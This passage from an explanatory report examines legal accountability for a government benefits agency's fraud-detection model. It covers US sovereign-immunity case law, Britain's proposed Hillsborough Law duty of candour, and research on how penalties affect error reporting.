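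The owner can make records harder to withhold by sending them out before anyone asks. If the benefits agency gave its inspector general the alarm log every month, nobody could refuse to hand it over after a scandal.

### When claimants can sue

Governments have special protection from lawsuits, which can prevent people harmed by a system from winning compensation in court. In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the government over the negligence of federal employees if a private person would be liable in the same circumstances. The Act's most important exception here is the *discretionary function exception*, which bars claims based on an official's use of discretion "whether or not the discretion involved be abused".

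Courts apply the discretionary function exception in two steps, which the Supreme Court set out in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) and refined in *United States v. Gaubert* (1991). First, they ask whether the official had a choice. If a law, regulation or policy specifically prescribed what to do, the exception doesn't apply. If the official had a choice, they ask whether it was the kind that could involve weighing social, economic or political considerations. If so, the government is protected, even if the official never thought about them.

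Kevan Berkovitz caught polio from a vaccine as a baby. His family said the government had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data that its own rules required. The Supreme Court let the case proceed because officials had no discretion to skip that step. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), by contrast, the Court rejected claims over a fatal fire on an airliner. The FAA had only spot-checked whether manufacturers met its safety standards, and the Court held that deciding how much to check was a policy choice.

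If the benefits agency were a US federal agency, the exception might apply to claims about the fraud model as follows.

| What the claimant complains about | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The agency accepted that the model would flag 3% of correct claims | Protected, because it weighed fraud against hardship |
| The agency had too few people to monitor the model | Protected, because dividing up staff is a policy choice |
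| The agency skipped a test that a rule specifically required | Not protected |
| A technician loaded last year's wage data by mistake | Probably not protected, because the mistake involved no policy |

Under M-25-21, agencies "must" test high-impact AI before launch, which could help a claimant if an agency did no testing. But the memo's monitoring rule applies only "where feasible", which leaves officials a choice. A claimant who overcame the exception would still need to show that a private person would be liable for similar conduct, which may be difficult for a late benefit payment.

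The exception is justified because without it, judges could second-guess every decision about how to spend public money. But it can also encourage owners to keep vague records, which make failures harder to find. An agency that binds itself to suspend the model at 1,100 flags a week, and then doesn't, may lose its protection. If it had promised only to "monitor performance", it would probably have kept that protection.

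People who are harmed may have other remedies. M-25-21 requires agencies to offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. A successful appeal would get a seasonal worker the missing benefit, though probably not the late fee on her rent. Some state courts are more generous. In 2022, seven years after they sued, Michigan's Supreme Court allowed people whom MiDAS had wrongly accused to seek damages under the state constitution, and the state settled for $20 million. It would be simpler for an agency to compensate people automatically when its own records show that it paid them late.

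### Britain's proposed duty of candour

Britain may soon punish officials who hide what they know. The Public Office (Accountability) Bill is known as the Hillsborough Law, after a 1989 crush at a football stadium that killed 97 people. An independent inquiry found in 2012 that the police had covered up their mistakes and blamed the fans. *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies* (Lawless, 2026) reports that the House of Commons passed the bill unanimously in July 2026, after the government agreed to include the intelligence services.

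The bill had reached the House of Lords by July 16, according to UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill*. Members were expected to approve it within weeks, but PoliticsHome's *The Hillsborough Law is not being scrutinsed enough* (2026) still called it a bill on October 29.

The Public Office (Accountability) Bill would require public authorities and officials to act with candour, transparency and frankness towards inquiries, inquests and similar investigations. Failing in this duty or misleading the public could bring up to two years in prison, according to *Public Office (Accountability) Bill moves through Parliament*, a summary by the law firm Keoghs. Authorities would also need codes of ethical conduct. The Bill would also make it an offence to breach a duty to prevent death or serious injury, according to UK Parliament's *Explanatory Notes*.

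Suppose the programme official had seen a test showing that the model flagged 12% of seasonal workers' correct claims. Under the bill, the official would have to tell an inquiry about it. That would help in cases like Robodebt and the Dutch affair, where inquiries had to work out who knew what. But the duty of candour would apply mainly once an investigation had begun. An official who never ran the test would have nothing to disclose, so the bill doesn't replace a duty to look for such failures.

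### Penalties and fear

People who want tougher penalties argue that officials will search harder for failures if they could lose their jobs for missing one. Psychological research partly supports this. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of experiments, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people think more carefully when they know in advance that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience cares about how they reached the decision, not only how it turned out. People who are held accountable only after committing themselves to a decision tend to defend it.

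This suggests that an owner should expect from the start to be asked about the search. A penalty that depends only on whether something went wrong is less useful and may encourage the owner to hide evidence.

Amy Edmondson found signs that hospital staff were hiding errors. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she compared eight hospital units and found more recorded medication errors in the better-led ones, the opposite of what she expected. Interviews and observation suggested that nurses in those units were more willing to report mistakes, while nurses elsewhere feared punishment. Eight units is a small sample, and leadership may also have affected how many errors nurses made.

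A change in Danish law provides more direct evidence. In 2001 Denmark made reporting by air traffic controllers confidential and protected them from punishment for most mistakes they reported promptly. Failing to report remained an offence. Reports of planes passing too close to each other rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50. Controllers are unlikely to have suddenly started making three times as many mistakes, so they had probably left many incidents unreported before the change. More reports don't prove that flying became safer, but people need to know about a problem before they can fix it.

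Officials can also avoid blame without hiding anything. Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) describes how they manage appearances, pass risky work to others, or follow rules so closely that nobody can fault their judgement. The owner of the fraud model might leave every difficult test to the supplier, or complete every form without tracing a flagged claim through to the bank account. Heavier penalties would make both tactics more attractive.

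The Danish approach seems the best to copy, although a failure in a benefits office is harder to define than two planes flying too close together. The benefits agency could promise not to discipline an owner who reports a failure within three working days, unless the owner intended the harm or was grossly careless. It should discipline an owner who skips the agreed search, ignores an alarm or deletes a record. The promise would cover only the agency's own staff, so the seasonal workers would still be entitled to compensation.
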